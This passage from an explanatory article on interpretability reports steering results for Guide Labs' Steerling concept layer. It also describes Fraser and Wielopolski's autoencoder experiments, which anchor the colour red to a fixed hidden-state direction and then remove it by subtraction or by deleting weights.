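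Their steering tests show a similar gap between representing a concept and responding to it. They added a concept's direction to the hidden states and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for concept presence and fluency. Before the extra training, steering raised concept presence from 0.03 to 1.07 but lowered fluency from 1.11 to 0.97. Roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any strength, a problem they link to less frequent concepts. The four short phases trained the model to respond to these additions. In a smaller comparison, the phases raised fluency under steering from 0.99 to 1.14 but concept presence only from 1.21 to 1.24, with little change on general benchmarks.

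If a customer fine-tuned Steerling on next-word prediction alone, its concept layer could go out of date in the same way as an old probe. The display would still show "legal" or "medical" even if the hidden state had changed. Checking those names against newly labelled text would reveal the problem. Outside tests of this kind would be especially useful because Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that its approach works, and built the concept labels and most of the measures itself.

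### Fixing a concept to a chosen direction

Fraser and Wielopolski worked with autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reproduce it. The network rescales these numbers so that the hidden state z always has length 1. For examples labelled "red", an extra loss pulls the state towards a fixed direction v:

L_anchor = 1 − z·v.

With v = (1, 0, 0, 0), a state of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.4, and a state equal to v has a loss of 0. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to move red to its intended position, and related colours ended up around it.

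Because the researchers knew which dimension encoded red, they could test its use without first fitting a probe. Subtracting the red component raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28. Replacing red with mid-grey would give an error of 0.25, so the network had lost almost all trace of the colour. Lime, cyan and purple were unaffected. Permanently deleting the weights for that dimension was less precise and damaged cyan as much as red. With added losses that pushed other colours away from the dimension, deletion affected red but not cyan.

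These figures come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. Across all the runs, subtracting red had a consistently selective effect, while the effect of deleting weights varied much more. The autoencoder's task also helped, because it can't reproduce red without using information about it. Next-word prediction gave much less support to Dingeto's designated words.

A little evidence suggests that the arrangement lasts. In the version with extra losses, one of the losses that kept other colours away fell to nearly zero halfway through the 1,500 training steps, and the dimension was still reserved for red at the end. However, the loss that attracted red was still active for much of that time. A stronger test would set every extra loss to zero, continue training on colour reproduction, and repeat the subtraction along the original direction. If the error on red no longer rose, a new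 probe could show whether red had moved or disappeared.

Fraser and Wielopolski have not tried the method on transformers. They point out that a transformer's residual connections, which carry earlier activations forward, might let information bypass an anchored layer, and that the losses for many anchored concepts could conflict.
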